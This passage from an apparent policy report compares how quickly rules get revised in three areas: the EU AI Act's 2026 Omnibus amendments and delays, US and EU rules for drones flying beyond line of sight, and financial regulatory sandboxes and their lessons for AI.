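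The new ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe links it to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Companies may not sell a system intended to produce such material. They also may not sell a general image generator that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use this way, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it.

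Other parts of the Act took effect on time. The original eight bans applied from February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the remaining rules from August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models did not have to wait for standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for those models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead. The duties that were delayed depended on standards, the slowest channel. But there are also far fewer developers of general-purpose models than sellers of high-risk systems, so that chapter would have been easier to bring in on schedule anyway.

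### Whether the EU updated the rules or postponed them

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gain Brussels time. Raposo thinks the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline leaves those demands in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (datenrecht.ch, 2026) also describes the amendment as mainly a postponement, with less relief elsewhere than expected.

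Parliament and the Council defend the delay as necessary for an orderly start. They explain in the Omnibus that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies would have faced much higher costs if the duties had applied on the original date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the vote, presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the law will make implementation more uniform across Europe.

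Raposo is right about the high-risk duties, which are the centre of the Act. Lawmakers delayed them because European administrations were not ready, not because of new evidence about AI. They settled most of the wording by December 2023, so the evidence behind it will be about four years old when the first of these duties apply in December 2027. In the margin model, with a gap that long and capability doubling every six months, a rule needs a 256-fold margin to be adequate on the day it first applies. Duties to document a system or check its training data may well have a margin that wide. The list of high-risk uses probably has a smaller one, although the Commission can extend the list by delegated act in the meantime.

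But the Omnibus did more than change dates. It makes 43 numbered amendments to the Act, and some of them change how strict it is:

- **Looser:** Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently. They must take measures to support such understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. Lawmakers also simplified paperwork for smaller firms and moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, to be regulated under its own safety law.
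- **Stricter:** Besides the new ban, the AI Office gains sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

The delay also loosens the law permanently for some products. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that went on sale before they apply, unless the company later changes its design significantly. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without meeting the duties. Under the original date, only tools launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. How much this exemption matters depends on how authorities interpret "significantly", since most AI companies update their products often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether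 or not their design changes.

The ban on nudifier apps is the clearest example of the EU acting on something it learned. Lawmakers attribute the ban to technological and social developments since they adopted the Act, and it began to apply less than seven months after the provisional deal. The yearly review of banned practices is meant to prompt this kind of change, but a public scandal seems to have done more to bring it about.

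The Omnibus also weakens Schrepel's claim that an adopted Act could not have been repaired after ChatGPT. Parliament and the Council took just over eight months to amend a law already in force, a fifth of the time they needed to create it. However, moving dates is much easier than designing a new chapter, and the August 2026 deadline forced everyone to hurry. An AI breakthrough would not come with such a deadline. An early AI Act would more likely have stayed wrong for some years than for good. Even eight months is long enough for METR's time horizon to double once or twice.

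### How the Act compares with other EU digital laws

Schrepel compared the AI Act with seven other EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Chips Act, which supports Europe's semiconductor industry. Schrepel read each law against 14 criteria, in four groups:

- **Monitoring:** whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether companies send it in real time, and whether computers can process it.
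- **Triggers:** whether the law defines indicators for revision, sets a timetable for reviews and makes them compulsory.
- **Means of change:** which procedures are available, where the Commission can use the faster ones, which parts of the law they reach, and whether they can both tighten and loosen it.
- **Learning:** whether some body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, whether officials must consult those affected, and whether they must assess the likely impact first.

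Nearly all eight laws require reviews, typically every three to five years, and most oblige regulators to gather some data. Few provide a way to detect problems between reviews. Only the Digital Services Act has anything close to real-time monitoring, and only it has substantial requirements for machine-readable reports. Only the Commission can start a formal revision of any of the eight. Schrepel calls this a bottleneck, because one institution has to notice the problem, understand it and act.

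The AI Act does better than most of the other laws. It has several review timetables for different parts, and more extensive duties to consult than almost any of the others. Its AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can recommend changes to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. Schrepel also praises the Act for naming grounds for revision, such as technological breakthroughs and new risks to health or fundamental rights.

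The Act does worse on data. It requires only a few regular reports on its own effects, such as yearly reports on police use of live facial recognition and on sandboxes. Companies must notify authorities of serious incidents, but only after they happen, and they do not have to send regulators a continuous feed of machine-readable data. The core definitions are also harder to change than the annexes.

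Schrepel's praise for the Act's triggers seems too generous. The Act lists subjects for the Commission to examine, including the resources of national authorities and the state of standards, but it does not set a level at which revision becomes compulsory. Schrepel wants automatic thresholds and a right for member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population to demand a review. Schrepel would also require officials at each scheduled review to propose specific changes or explain why they were leaving the law unchanged.

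The study measures what the laws provide for, not how well those provisions work. By its measure, the AI Act is among the most adaptable of the eight laws, yet two years after it entered into force, lawmakers had to postpone its central duties because the standards were unfinished. None of the 14 criteria would have predicted the delay. A law with a good revision procedure can still fail because an outside body misses its deadline.

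### Whether broad principles make revision unnecessary

Some lawyers think legislators could avoid most of this trouble by writing broad principles and letting officials and courts apply them to new technology. A duty to keep products safe does not go out of date when the products change. On this view, procedures for revising the law add complexity without achieving anything that interpretation could not.

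Schrepel replies that the Act's 2021 draft relied on broad categories of use so that it would last, yet it failed within two years. Broad wording can cover new examples of something the drafters understood, but it can't help when their basic assumption is wrong. Here, they assumed that every AI system has a purpose.

This reply is only partly convincing. The 2021 draft defined AI broadly, but its duties depended on a list of purposes rather than a broad principle. A general duty on developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm would have covered ChatGPT from the start. The draft's classification failed, so the episode is a better argument against detailed categories than against principles.

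The nudifier ban relies on a principle that can stay current without amendments to the Act. A company's safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so companies must do more when better filters become available. The compute threshold, by contrast, is fixed at 10²⁵ operations. Any developer can calculate whether its model exceeds that number, but the number becomes less meaningful every year.

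Companies have to guess how much any broad duty requires, and the Act's general wording did not remove the need for further legislation. The Act already prohibited harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people, yet Parliament and the Council saw an "urgent need" for an explicit ban on nudifier apps. Broad principles probably reduce how often lawmakers must revise a law, but lawmakers will still have to revise it when they want to forbid something clearly.

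### Whether frequent revision undermines legal certainty

Critics of frequent revision object that companies cannot plan if the rules keep changing, and that officials with too much freedom to rewrite them may act arbitrarily. Small firms have the most to lose, because they often have no legal department to follow each change. Schrepel takes these concerns seriously and warns against replacing rigid rules with volatile ones.

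Schrepel responds that rules can change and still provide legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice requires that people be able to know precisely what their obligations are. If a law states in advance when officials will review it, what evidence will prompt a change and what procedure they will follow, companies can plan for the revision too. Schrepel adds that outdated rules also create uncertainty, because nobody knows which ones authorities will still enforce. Schrepel also says lawmakers can give small firms exemptions or longer deadlines.

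Schrepel argues that adaptive rules need not confuse anyone, citing traffic lights in Amsterdam that change their timing when sensors detect waiting cyclists, many of whom never notice. The comparison is weak because a cyclist only has to look at the light and stop, while a company may need a year or more to redesign and document a product. If the rules changed every few months, such a company could always be preparing for the wrong version.

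The Omnibus is better evidence, and it partly supports Schrepel. Companies knew from 2024 that the high-risk duties would apply in August 2026. Less than three months before that date, they learned of a provisional deal to delay the duties, and the delay became law in the final week. Firms that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had gambled on a postponement benefited. The uncertainty came from a fixed date that the EU could not keep. If the Act had tied the date to the publication of the standards, companies could have followed the standards' progress and planned around it, but slow standards bodies could then have delayed the duties indefinitely.

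## Drone rules in the United States and Europe

The EU changed its AI Act by amending the text, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly used waivers rather than amendments for drones. Since 2016 it has kept a strict requirement that someone be able to see the drone, and has waived it for operators who persuade the agency that they can fly safely out of sight. The EU also restricts out-of-sight flights, but its aviation officials can update the method for judging them without new legislation.

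### Why flight beyond line of sight is contested

Part 107, the FAA's main rule for drones under 55 pounds, requires people on the ground to keep the drone in sight and watch the sky around it. The drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft and steer away from them, as pilots of crewed aircraft do. It must also give way to every other aircraft.

A company that delivers parcels or inspects power lines by drone needs to fly much further than anyone can see. If it has to post observers along the route, it loses much of the saving. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, but stresses that the safety design has to be right.

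When nobody can see a drone, its operator needs technology to detect other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reviews the options. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position at least once a second, and a drone operator with a receiver can detect them from a few miles away. But gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and crop dusters and some helicopters don't need one where they fly. These aircraft often fly below 500 feet, at the same heights as drones.

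Other sensors can detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but all have weaknesses. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds. Microphones pick up wind and motorway traffic, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move.

### Fourteen years of American rulemaking

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Congress tells the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace |
| 2014 | The FAA grants its first case-by-case exemptions |
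| June 2016 | The FAA issues Part 107 |
| 2017–2020 | The Integration Pilot Program tests more complex flights |
| October 2020 | A successor programme, BEYOND, begins |
| 2021 | The FAA changes its rule on night flights and starts work on flights beyond line of sight |
| March 2022 | An advisory committee recommends rules for those flights |
| May 2024 | Congress sets deadlines for a proposal and a final rule |
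| August 2025 | The FAA publishes its proposal, Part 108 |
| July 2026 | The final version goes to the White House for review |
| 7 December 2026 | The FAA misses Congress's deadline for the final rule |

The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations supply data for larger ones. Part 107 was a big step because it allowed anyone who passed a test to fly a small drone commercially without asking permission for each job, as long as they flew by day, at low altitude and within sight. Nearly half a million people have qualified as pilots under it, according to Daleo's *The Great Drone Debate* (2026).

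The FAA took just under five years to revise one of Part 107's main limits, its restriction on night flying. Pilots needed a waiver to fly at night until April 2021, when a new rule allowed trained pilots to do so without one if their drones carry anti-collision lights.

Replacing the line-of-sight limit has taken longer. In May 2023, more than a year after the advisory committee reported, the FAA was still reviewing the committee's recommendations and asked the public further questions in *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations* (2023). Congress then gave the agency until September 2024 to publish a proposal. The White House received a draft late that year, sent it back without publishing it, and received it again for review in May 2025, as FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* recounts. In June, President Trump ordered the FAA to publish a proposal within 30 days. He also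 set a deadline for the final rule, 1 February 2026 according to DroneXL (2026).

The proposal came out in August 2025, nearly 11 months after Congress's first deadline. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the FAA sent the final version to the White House on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it was still there on the morning of 8 December, the day after Congress's second deadline. The final rule also missed the president's deadline. The work has now lasted about five years, compared with the four-year average that GAO found in 2009 for its case-study rules.

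### How a waiver works

An operator who wants to fly beyond line of sight under Part 107 goes through four steps:

1. The operator works out which parts of Part 107 the flight would break and applies through the FAA's website.
2. The application describes the flight and explains why it would be as safe as one that follows the rule. For flights beyond line of sight, the operator has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Most successful applicants have relied on ADS-B receivers.
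3. FAA staff assess the risk and approve the application, deny it or return it. They now use AI tools to help, but a person has to check the output.
4. If the FAA approves, the operator receives a certificate with conditions attached. It can cover the same kind of flight many times, but only for that operator.

A company that wants to carry other people's goods beyond line of sight for payment can't use this route. It needs an air carrier certificate, as a small airline does, and usually exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. The Transportation Department's Inspector General audited the system in June 2025. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the audit found the time needed to issue these certificates had fallen from an average of 2.5 years to between six and eight months. Even so, only seven drone operators held one by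 the end of 2025.

The FAA has aimed to decide on ordinary waivers within 90 days, but applicants have often found the process slower than that and confusing. More than half of the 15 industry representatives interviewed for GAO's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023) said the agency had not clearly explained what it was looking for, and some received conflicting answers from different FAA offices. In fairness to the agency, FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* reports that many applications are two sentences or less, far too short for anyone to judge the risk.

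Most waiver requests have failed. By October 2016 the FAA had approved 31 and rejected 71, according to DroneLife (2017). Between fiscal years 2019 and 2021 it received 17,098 requests and approved 3,492, about a fifth, according to DroneVideos' *New GAO Report Cites Major Obstacles to FAA Approval of Drone Flights*. These figures cover every kind of Part 107 waiver.

Approvals have risen quickly since then. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the industry's trade body, counted 809 waivers in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2023. Of these, 203 were for flights beyond line of sight, its chief executive, Michael Robbins, writes in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. By December 2025, GAO put the total for such flights at over 1,000. The counts don't fully agree, since the Inspector General found only 190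 by October 2024, but they all point to much faster growth in the last two years, while the line-of-sight rule did not change.

### Whether waivers made the rule flexible or postponed its replacement

Waivers and similar approvals have let the FAA test operations that Part 107 forbids. In July 2024 it authorised several companies to fly beyond line of sight in the same airspace in North Texas, which no American operators had done before. The companies coordinated their flights through a shared traffic system. In its Part 108 proposal, the FAA wrote that these flights had taught it how much of such a system companies can run themselves. This approach resembles the staged release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend for AI.

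The agency learned less from its larger test programmes. According to HSToday, the Inspector General had already found that the first, which ended in 2020, had problems with planning and data and did not fully meet participants' expectations. Its successor, BEYOND, was meant to help operators move from waivers to established rules. By the time of the 2025 audit, its participants had made more than 44,000 flights beyond line of sight, but only about 2% of them without a visual observer, a person posted to keep watch. Two participants made 95% of the flights. The FAA therefore has very little data on the flights without observers that its new rule is supposed to allow.

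The U.S. Department of Transportation and its Inspector General disagree about how useful the data are. In August 2026, the department described them as critical information that had shaped the coming rule. The Inspector General concluded that they were of limited use for rulemaking, and also found that the FAA did not combine data from its different offices. The Inspector General's view is more convincing, because the data include too few flights without observers to settle much. GAO had also found in 2023 that the FAA had no formal process for learning from its waiver reviews and pilot programmes.

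Regulation was only part of the problem. BEYOND's participants met one of their six operational targets, and all of them blamed technological obstacles and the lack of a traffic management system for drones. A new rule in 2022 would not have solved either problem. Congress has extended the programme to 2029, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. According to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026), the second phase will cover airports, controlled airspace and cross-border flights.

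It is harder to tell whether waivers delayed the rule. They could have satisfied the most influential companies, leaving them little reason to push for reform. But AUVSI has lobbied for a rule for years, and Robbins argues that waivers "were never meant to be a long-term solution." The delays that have been explained had other causes, including the White House's return of the first draft and a dispute over which aircraft must give way. Waivers probably made the delay easier to tolerate for the operators who had them but were not its main cause.

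The waivers also created new interests for a general rule to accommodate, because companies that built their business around individual permissions don't want to start again. The trade body AUVSI complains about the "patchwork" of waivers in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, but it has also asked the FAA for a way to move current waiver holders to the new system.

In the 2024 law, Congress made it easier for the FAA to permit drone operations by waiver instead of starting a rulemaking, as a 2026 notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation explains. A waiver is faster, but a small firm still has to build its own safety case even when a larger competitor has already won approval for nearly the same flight.

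AI may speed up these decisions while making the agency less open to new ideas. In *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, Evans warns that a model trained on past approvals will favour applications that look like them. The first application for a new kind of flight would therefore do badly.

Waivers also can only loosen rules. If ordinary drone flights turned out to be more dangerous than the FAA thought, granting fewer waivers would not help, because most pilots don't need one. The FAA can close airspace at short notice with a temporary flight restriction, as it does around wildfires, but it would need another rulemaking to permanently tighten the everyday requirements for everyone. Similarly, an AI regulator that relied on waivers could quickly relax a rule that had become too strict, but if a jump in capabilities made a rule too weak, it would need some other power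 to respond.

### The dispute over who gives way

Part 108 would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, to fly beyond line of sight below 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The most contested part is right of way. Drones must yield to all other aircraft under Part 107, but the proposal would often require a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position to yield to the drone. The exceptions include aircraft landing at or leaving airports and heliports, flights in busy controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

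The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which depend on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The best argument for this is that pilots can't yield to something they haven't seen, and small drones are hard to see from a moving aircraft. The FAA once made a similar point when it told GAO that the advisory committee's approach overlooked the limitations of low-flying aircraft without transmitters, and of police and defence aircraft that may switch theirs off. The FAA's own proposal nevertheless takes much the same approach as the committee's.

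Drone companies reply that requiring more sensors could make flying less safe, because a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something. They also consider ADS-B more effective than cameras or microphones, so they would prefer more aircraft to broadcast their positions with it. The FAA agrees about the long-term direction, and its strategy calls for moving away from an airspace "that accommodates the least equipped users".

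To make this affordable, the agency plans to set requirements for a portable transmitter that would work in any crewed aircraft. This may be difficult because, in 2024 tests, the signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could multiply. The FAA has not approved such devices for general use. It had already written a standard for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of the cost. Some pilots also object on privacy grounds, because anyone with a receiver can track an aircraft that broadcasts.

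The pilots have the stronger safety argument for now, because the proposal depends on equipment that glider and balloon pilots can't yet easily buy. The industry is right that waiting has drawbacks and that case-by-case approval can't support nationwide deliveries. The FAA could satisfy both sides more easily if it first allowed routine flights where few crewed aircraft fly low.

The dispute also helps explain why the rule is late. Part 108 would loosen the rules for drone companies and tighten them for some pilots of crewed aircraft, so those pilots have good reason to resist. AirData, a drone software company, counts nearly 3,100 public comments, more than half of them about right of way. The law requires the FAA to review every substantive comment and respond to the significant concerns (DLA Piper, 2025). The pilots' association asked for a revised proposal before any final rule. In January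 2026, the agency instead chose a quicker option and invited comments on these issues for another 14 days (FAA, 2026).

### Europe's risk categories

The EU replaced its members' separate drone rules with a common system, which has applied since 31 December 2020. It sorts flights by risk:

| Category | Typical flight | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds | None for the individual flight |
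| Specific | A flight beyond line of sight, or one that breaks another limit of the open category | A declaration for some standard flights, otherwise usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment |
| Certified | A drone that carries passengers, or a large one over crowds | Certification of the drone and its operator, much as for crewed aircraft |

In Europe, most operators who want to fly drones beyond line of sight still need an authorisation from a national aviation authority. But the EU treats these flights as an ordinary category with a published method for assessing them, while the FAA treats them as exceptions to a rule that forbids them. American operators complained to GAO that they could not tell what the FAA wanted, and a published method addresses part of that complaint.

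JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, writes the method, which is called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator first estimates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The operator then estimates the risk of meeting another aircraft in that airspace. Precautions can reduce both estimates. The two estimates together determine which of six levels applies, and a higher level requires stronger proof that the drone is reliable and the crew well trained.

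The EU can update SORA, the risk assessment method it uses for drones, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Those two bodies passed a broad aviation law, and the Commission set out the drone categories in a more detailed regulation under it. That regulation requires a risk assessment but doesn't fix every step. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes SORA as an accepted way to comply, and its executive director can replace the method by decision. An operator can also propose a different method if it is equally safe. The AI Act's compute threshold is harder to change because changing it requires a delegated act.

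EASA has used this power slowly. It adopted SORA in 2019 and the next major version in 2025, a year after JARUS finished it. The new version measures ground risk by population density instead of broad labels such as "populated". The six years between versions were longer than the FAA took to change its rule on night flights, although EASA added ready-made assessments for common kinds of flight in the meantime.

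Other parts of the system were late too. The Commission created standard scenarios that let operators make some flights after filing a declaration, including short flights beyond line of sight over ground they control. It then postponed these scenarios from December 2021 to January 2024, largely because technical standards for the drones were not ready. Unfinished standards later delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties as well. Detailed rules for the certified category began to arrive only in 2024. National authorities also differ in staff and experience, so an operator's wait depends partly on the country.

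### Comparing safety and deployment

The number of approvals is a poor way to compare the two systems. One American waiver or European authorisation may cover a single job or thousands of flights. McNabb reports that American approvals for flight beyond line of sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, but the 2023 figure must include many permissions besides waivers. The numbers of drones and pilots reflect demand more than the rules. The FAA expected the American commercial fleet to pass one million by the end of 2025, even though the line-of-sight limit was still in force.

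Flight counts are more useful, but they are too small to prove that accidents such as collisions with other aircraft are rare enough. BEYOND's first phase ended with over 48,000 flights beyond line of sight. If none of them ended in such a collision, the usual statistical rule divides three by the number of flights to give a 95% upper limit of about one collision in 16,000 flights. At that rate, a delivery network that made a million flights a year could have up to about 60 collisions a year. Nearly all of the BEYOND flights had an observer, so the upper limit for flights without one is far higher.

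AI regulators would face the same statistical difficulty if they relied on small trials to rule out rare disasters. A trial can reveal common problems quickly, but a clean record in a few thousand uses is little evidence against a harm that occurs once in a million.

Near misses are even harder to count. Each month the FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports, mostly from people who saw something briefly and could not confirm what it was. More reports could mean more dangerous flying, or just more people looking out for drones.

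In the best-known recent American collision, in January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The drone's pilot had flown it more than two kilometres away and lost sight of it, in airspace that the FAA had closed because of the fires. No lenient waiver was involved, and the rules already prohibited the flight in more than one way, so stricter wording would not have prevented the collision. Better enforcement, or software that kept the drone out of closed airspace, might have.

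Even good accident figures would not show which system is better without adjusting for where people fly. The United States has much more private flying than any European country, so a drone at the same height may be more likely to meet a small plane. Authorities also differ in how many illegal flights they detect and which incidents operators have to report. A low accident rate may therefore reflect good rules, little air traffic or incomplete records. A fair test would compare collisions and near misses per flight hour, for similar drones in similar airspace, before and after a rule change. The United States could provide such a test if the White House releases Part 108, but the FAA would have to start collecting comparable data before the new flights begin.

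## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and AI

Financial regulators have for a decade run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials more formal than the FAA's drone programmes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015. In a ten-year review of its innovation services, the FCA counted more than 95 other regulators that had copied it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now want sandboxes for AI.

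Supporters expect sandboxes to help new firms reach the market and to help regulators learn which rules need changing. Economists have measured the benefit to firms fairly well. There is much less evidence that regulators learn from sandboxes, and only that learning could make rules quicker to revise.

### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes these stages:

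| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Staff decide whether the application meets the criteria | 2–3 weeks |
| Full assessment | A panel of senior officials accepts or rejects it | 8–12 weeks |
| Preparation | The firm and its case officer plan the test and its safeguards | About 4 weeks |
| Authorisation | The firm applies for a restricted licence, if it needs one | Varies |
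| Testing | The firm tries the product on real customers | About 6 months |
| Exit | The firm reports its results and can apply for a full licence | Within 3 months |

A firm that keeps to this schedule reports its results roughly nine to 13 months after applying, plus the time it takes to get a licence. Its case officer will learn some things sooner.

The sandbox gives firms only limited relief from the rules. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, tests are usually short and involve a limited number of customers, and a restricted licence covers only the agreed test. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules that are too difficult for a firm to meet during the test, but it can't waive national or international law. If neither a waiver nor individual guidance is possible, it can promise in a letter not to take disciplinary action over the test. Customers keep any claims they have against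 the firm.

Admission has become much harder. The FCA accepted 172 of the 629 applications it received up to the end of 2023, or 27%. The FCA's performance page, *Theme 4*, shows that it accepted 10% of 142 applications in 2025/26, or about 14 firms. The FCA most often rejected applicants because they didn't need its support or weren't doing anything new. It now often turns away peer-to-peer lenders, for example, because their business has become conventional.

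Many firms accepted into the FCA's sandbox never run a test. In the ten-year review, 44% of accepted firms in wholesale finance had tested their product, compared with 36% in retail lending and 25% of those that wanted to issue fund shares as digital tokens. If 40% of the latest entrants run a test, the FCA will have about six new trials to learn from. The share may be higher now that the FCA gives priority to firms that are ready to start.

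### What firms gain

The best evidence on the benefit to firms comes from *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), by Cornelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements. They used data on the money British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and 2019 to compare firms that joined the sandbox with similar firms that didn't. Because firms joined at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of joining from a general boom in investment.

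Firms raised about 15% more capital after they joined the sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. That increase is relative, so a 20% chance would become 30%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helps because investors learn more about the firm and the firm spends less on working out the rules. The gains were larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. More of the money came from first-time investors and from abroad. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer's advice less.

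*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) points out that the study does not rule out a simpler explanation, that admission acts as a "stamp of approval". Investors may take the FCA's choice as a sign of quality even if the firm learns nothing from the test. Foreign and first-time investors would be especially likely to rely on such a signal. The finding about chief executives fits the advice explanation better, but investors may also trust a firm run by a financial lawyer more to begin with. The FCA seems to have noticed that firms value the signal, because it asks them not to apply for the sake of an endorsement.

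Selection could also account for some of the effect. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* favour firms with a well-developed plan and the resources to test it. Firms often reach that point shortly before they raise money, and comparing firms that entered at different dates does not fully remove this problem.

These doubts matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to fund a sandbox for start-ups, but less to the question of revision speed. Even if the whole 15% is a real effect, it measures how investors treat firms, not whether the FCA wrote better rules.

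### Whether regulators learn

Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that a decade of sandboxes has produced hardly any evidence that they improved regulation or public welfare. Sandboxes also give regulators a skewed sample of firms. Firms that designed their products to comply with existing law have no reason to apply, and neither do firms that claim the law doesn't cover them. Regulators therefore hear mostly from firms that want a particular rule relaxed, and may learn little about the firms most likely to ignore it.

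Allen's other main worry is regulatory capture, which happens when officials put the interests of the industry they regulate above those of the public. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from firms may gradually adopt the firms' views, especially if they don't understand the technology well enough to challenge them. In a sandbox, the regulator has also chosen the firm and shares responsibility for its success. Allen fears that regulators become "cheerleaders" for their firms and grow reluctant to tell other regulators about problems.

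Officials can learn from companies without relaxing any rules. Many regulators run innovation offices, which answer firms' questions about how the law applies to a new product. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by the United Nations' UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that sandboxes worldwide had supported around 100 firms, while a single Dutch innovation office had helped about 600. The Dutch markets regulator also changed its interpretation of some rules because of what it heard through the office.

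The same report concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions that arise in sandbox tests without a live test. Allen notes that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Each firm needs individual attention, and staff who supervise six small trials can't spend that time rewriting a rule for the whole industry. An underfunded sandbox could therefore slow the revision of rules.

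Allen is right that the evidence is missing, but few people have looked for it. Researchers can count investments and patents much more easily than they can trace a rule's wording back to a sandbox trial. Some of Allen's case against AI sandboxes has also dated quickly, especially the claim that generative AI has few uses in business. The worry about regulatory capture doesn't depend on that claim, and probably grows as the technology gets more complicated.

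### Testing in several countries at once

AI companies usually release a model in many countries, so a national trial may miss much of what matters. Financial regulators have tried joint trials, with poor results. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators, received 44 applications for a pilot in 2019 and moved eight firms to the planning stage. None of the eight produced a test plan that satisfied every regulator involved, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Financial Innovation Network announces plans to improve*.

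GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) describes the second attempt. The network created a single application form and gave each firm a lead regulator. It received 38 applications and accepted nine, two of which reached a live test. The exercise involved 23 regulators and took 14 months.

The main obstacle was that a firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to test, and the criteria varied widely. Some firms applied to more than a dozen regulators without preparing for each one's requirements. The lead regulators also had to do far more coordination than in an ordinary sandbox.

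Both products that reached testing were tools regulators could use themselves. Bedrock AI's software searched Canadian companies' filings for signs of trouble, and BR-AG developed a sustainability reporting template. The regulators found both useful. But neither test showed how a risky consumer product behaves under relaxed rules in two countries, which was the harder question.

### When the trial terms become permanent

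Canada's securities regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to decide how to treat cryptoasset trading platforms. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) studies what happened to these platforms during and after the trials.

The regulators reduced the biggest danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' assets. This had already happened at QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange that collapsed in 2019, and happened again at the much larger FTX in 2022. The regulators handled unfamiliar risks less well, tending to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. This is a serious failure because one of the main reasons to run a sandbox is to learn about new risks before they cause harm.

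The relaxed terms also outlasted the sandbox. When the trials ended, the platforms still couldn't comply with ordinary securities law. In Allen's account, the regulators had to choose between shutting them down and making their exemptions permanent. By then, closing the platforms would have hurt their customers and employees. Sarro found 19 platforms operating under individual waivers, sometimes on different terms that nobody had publicly explained. Regulators also tolerated trading in some cryptoassets in 2023 and 2024, despite public statements suggesting that the terms forbade it.

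Regulators can at least revise the terms they set for individual firms. Canada's securities regulators amended their 2016 decision on AngelList, a website for investing in start-ups, in 2018, 2019 and 2023, according to the list of decisions kept by their umbrella body, the CSA. But amending one firm's terms doesn't help its competitors, so a regulator can revise waivers quite often while the rule for everyone else stays out of date, as the FAA did with drones.

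Sarro suggests that lawmakers decide in advance when regulators must replace individual waivers with a general rule. This would address the problem more directly than a stricter time limit on the trial, because Canada's exemptions continued after the trials ended.

### Rules that sandboxes helped to change

The clearest recent case of a sandbox affecting a general rule concerns stablecoins, cryptoassets meant to keep a steady value because their issuer holds safe assets to back them. In November 2025 the FCA invited issuers to test its planned rules. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, 20 firms applied and the FCA chose four, including Revolut, a large financial technology company. Testing was due to start in the first quarter of 2026, and the FCA published its final rules at the end of June.

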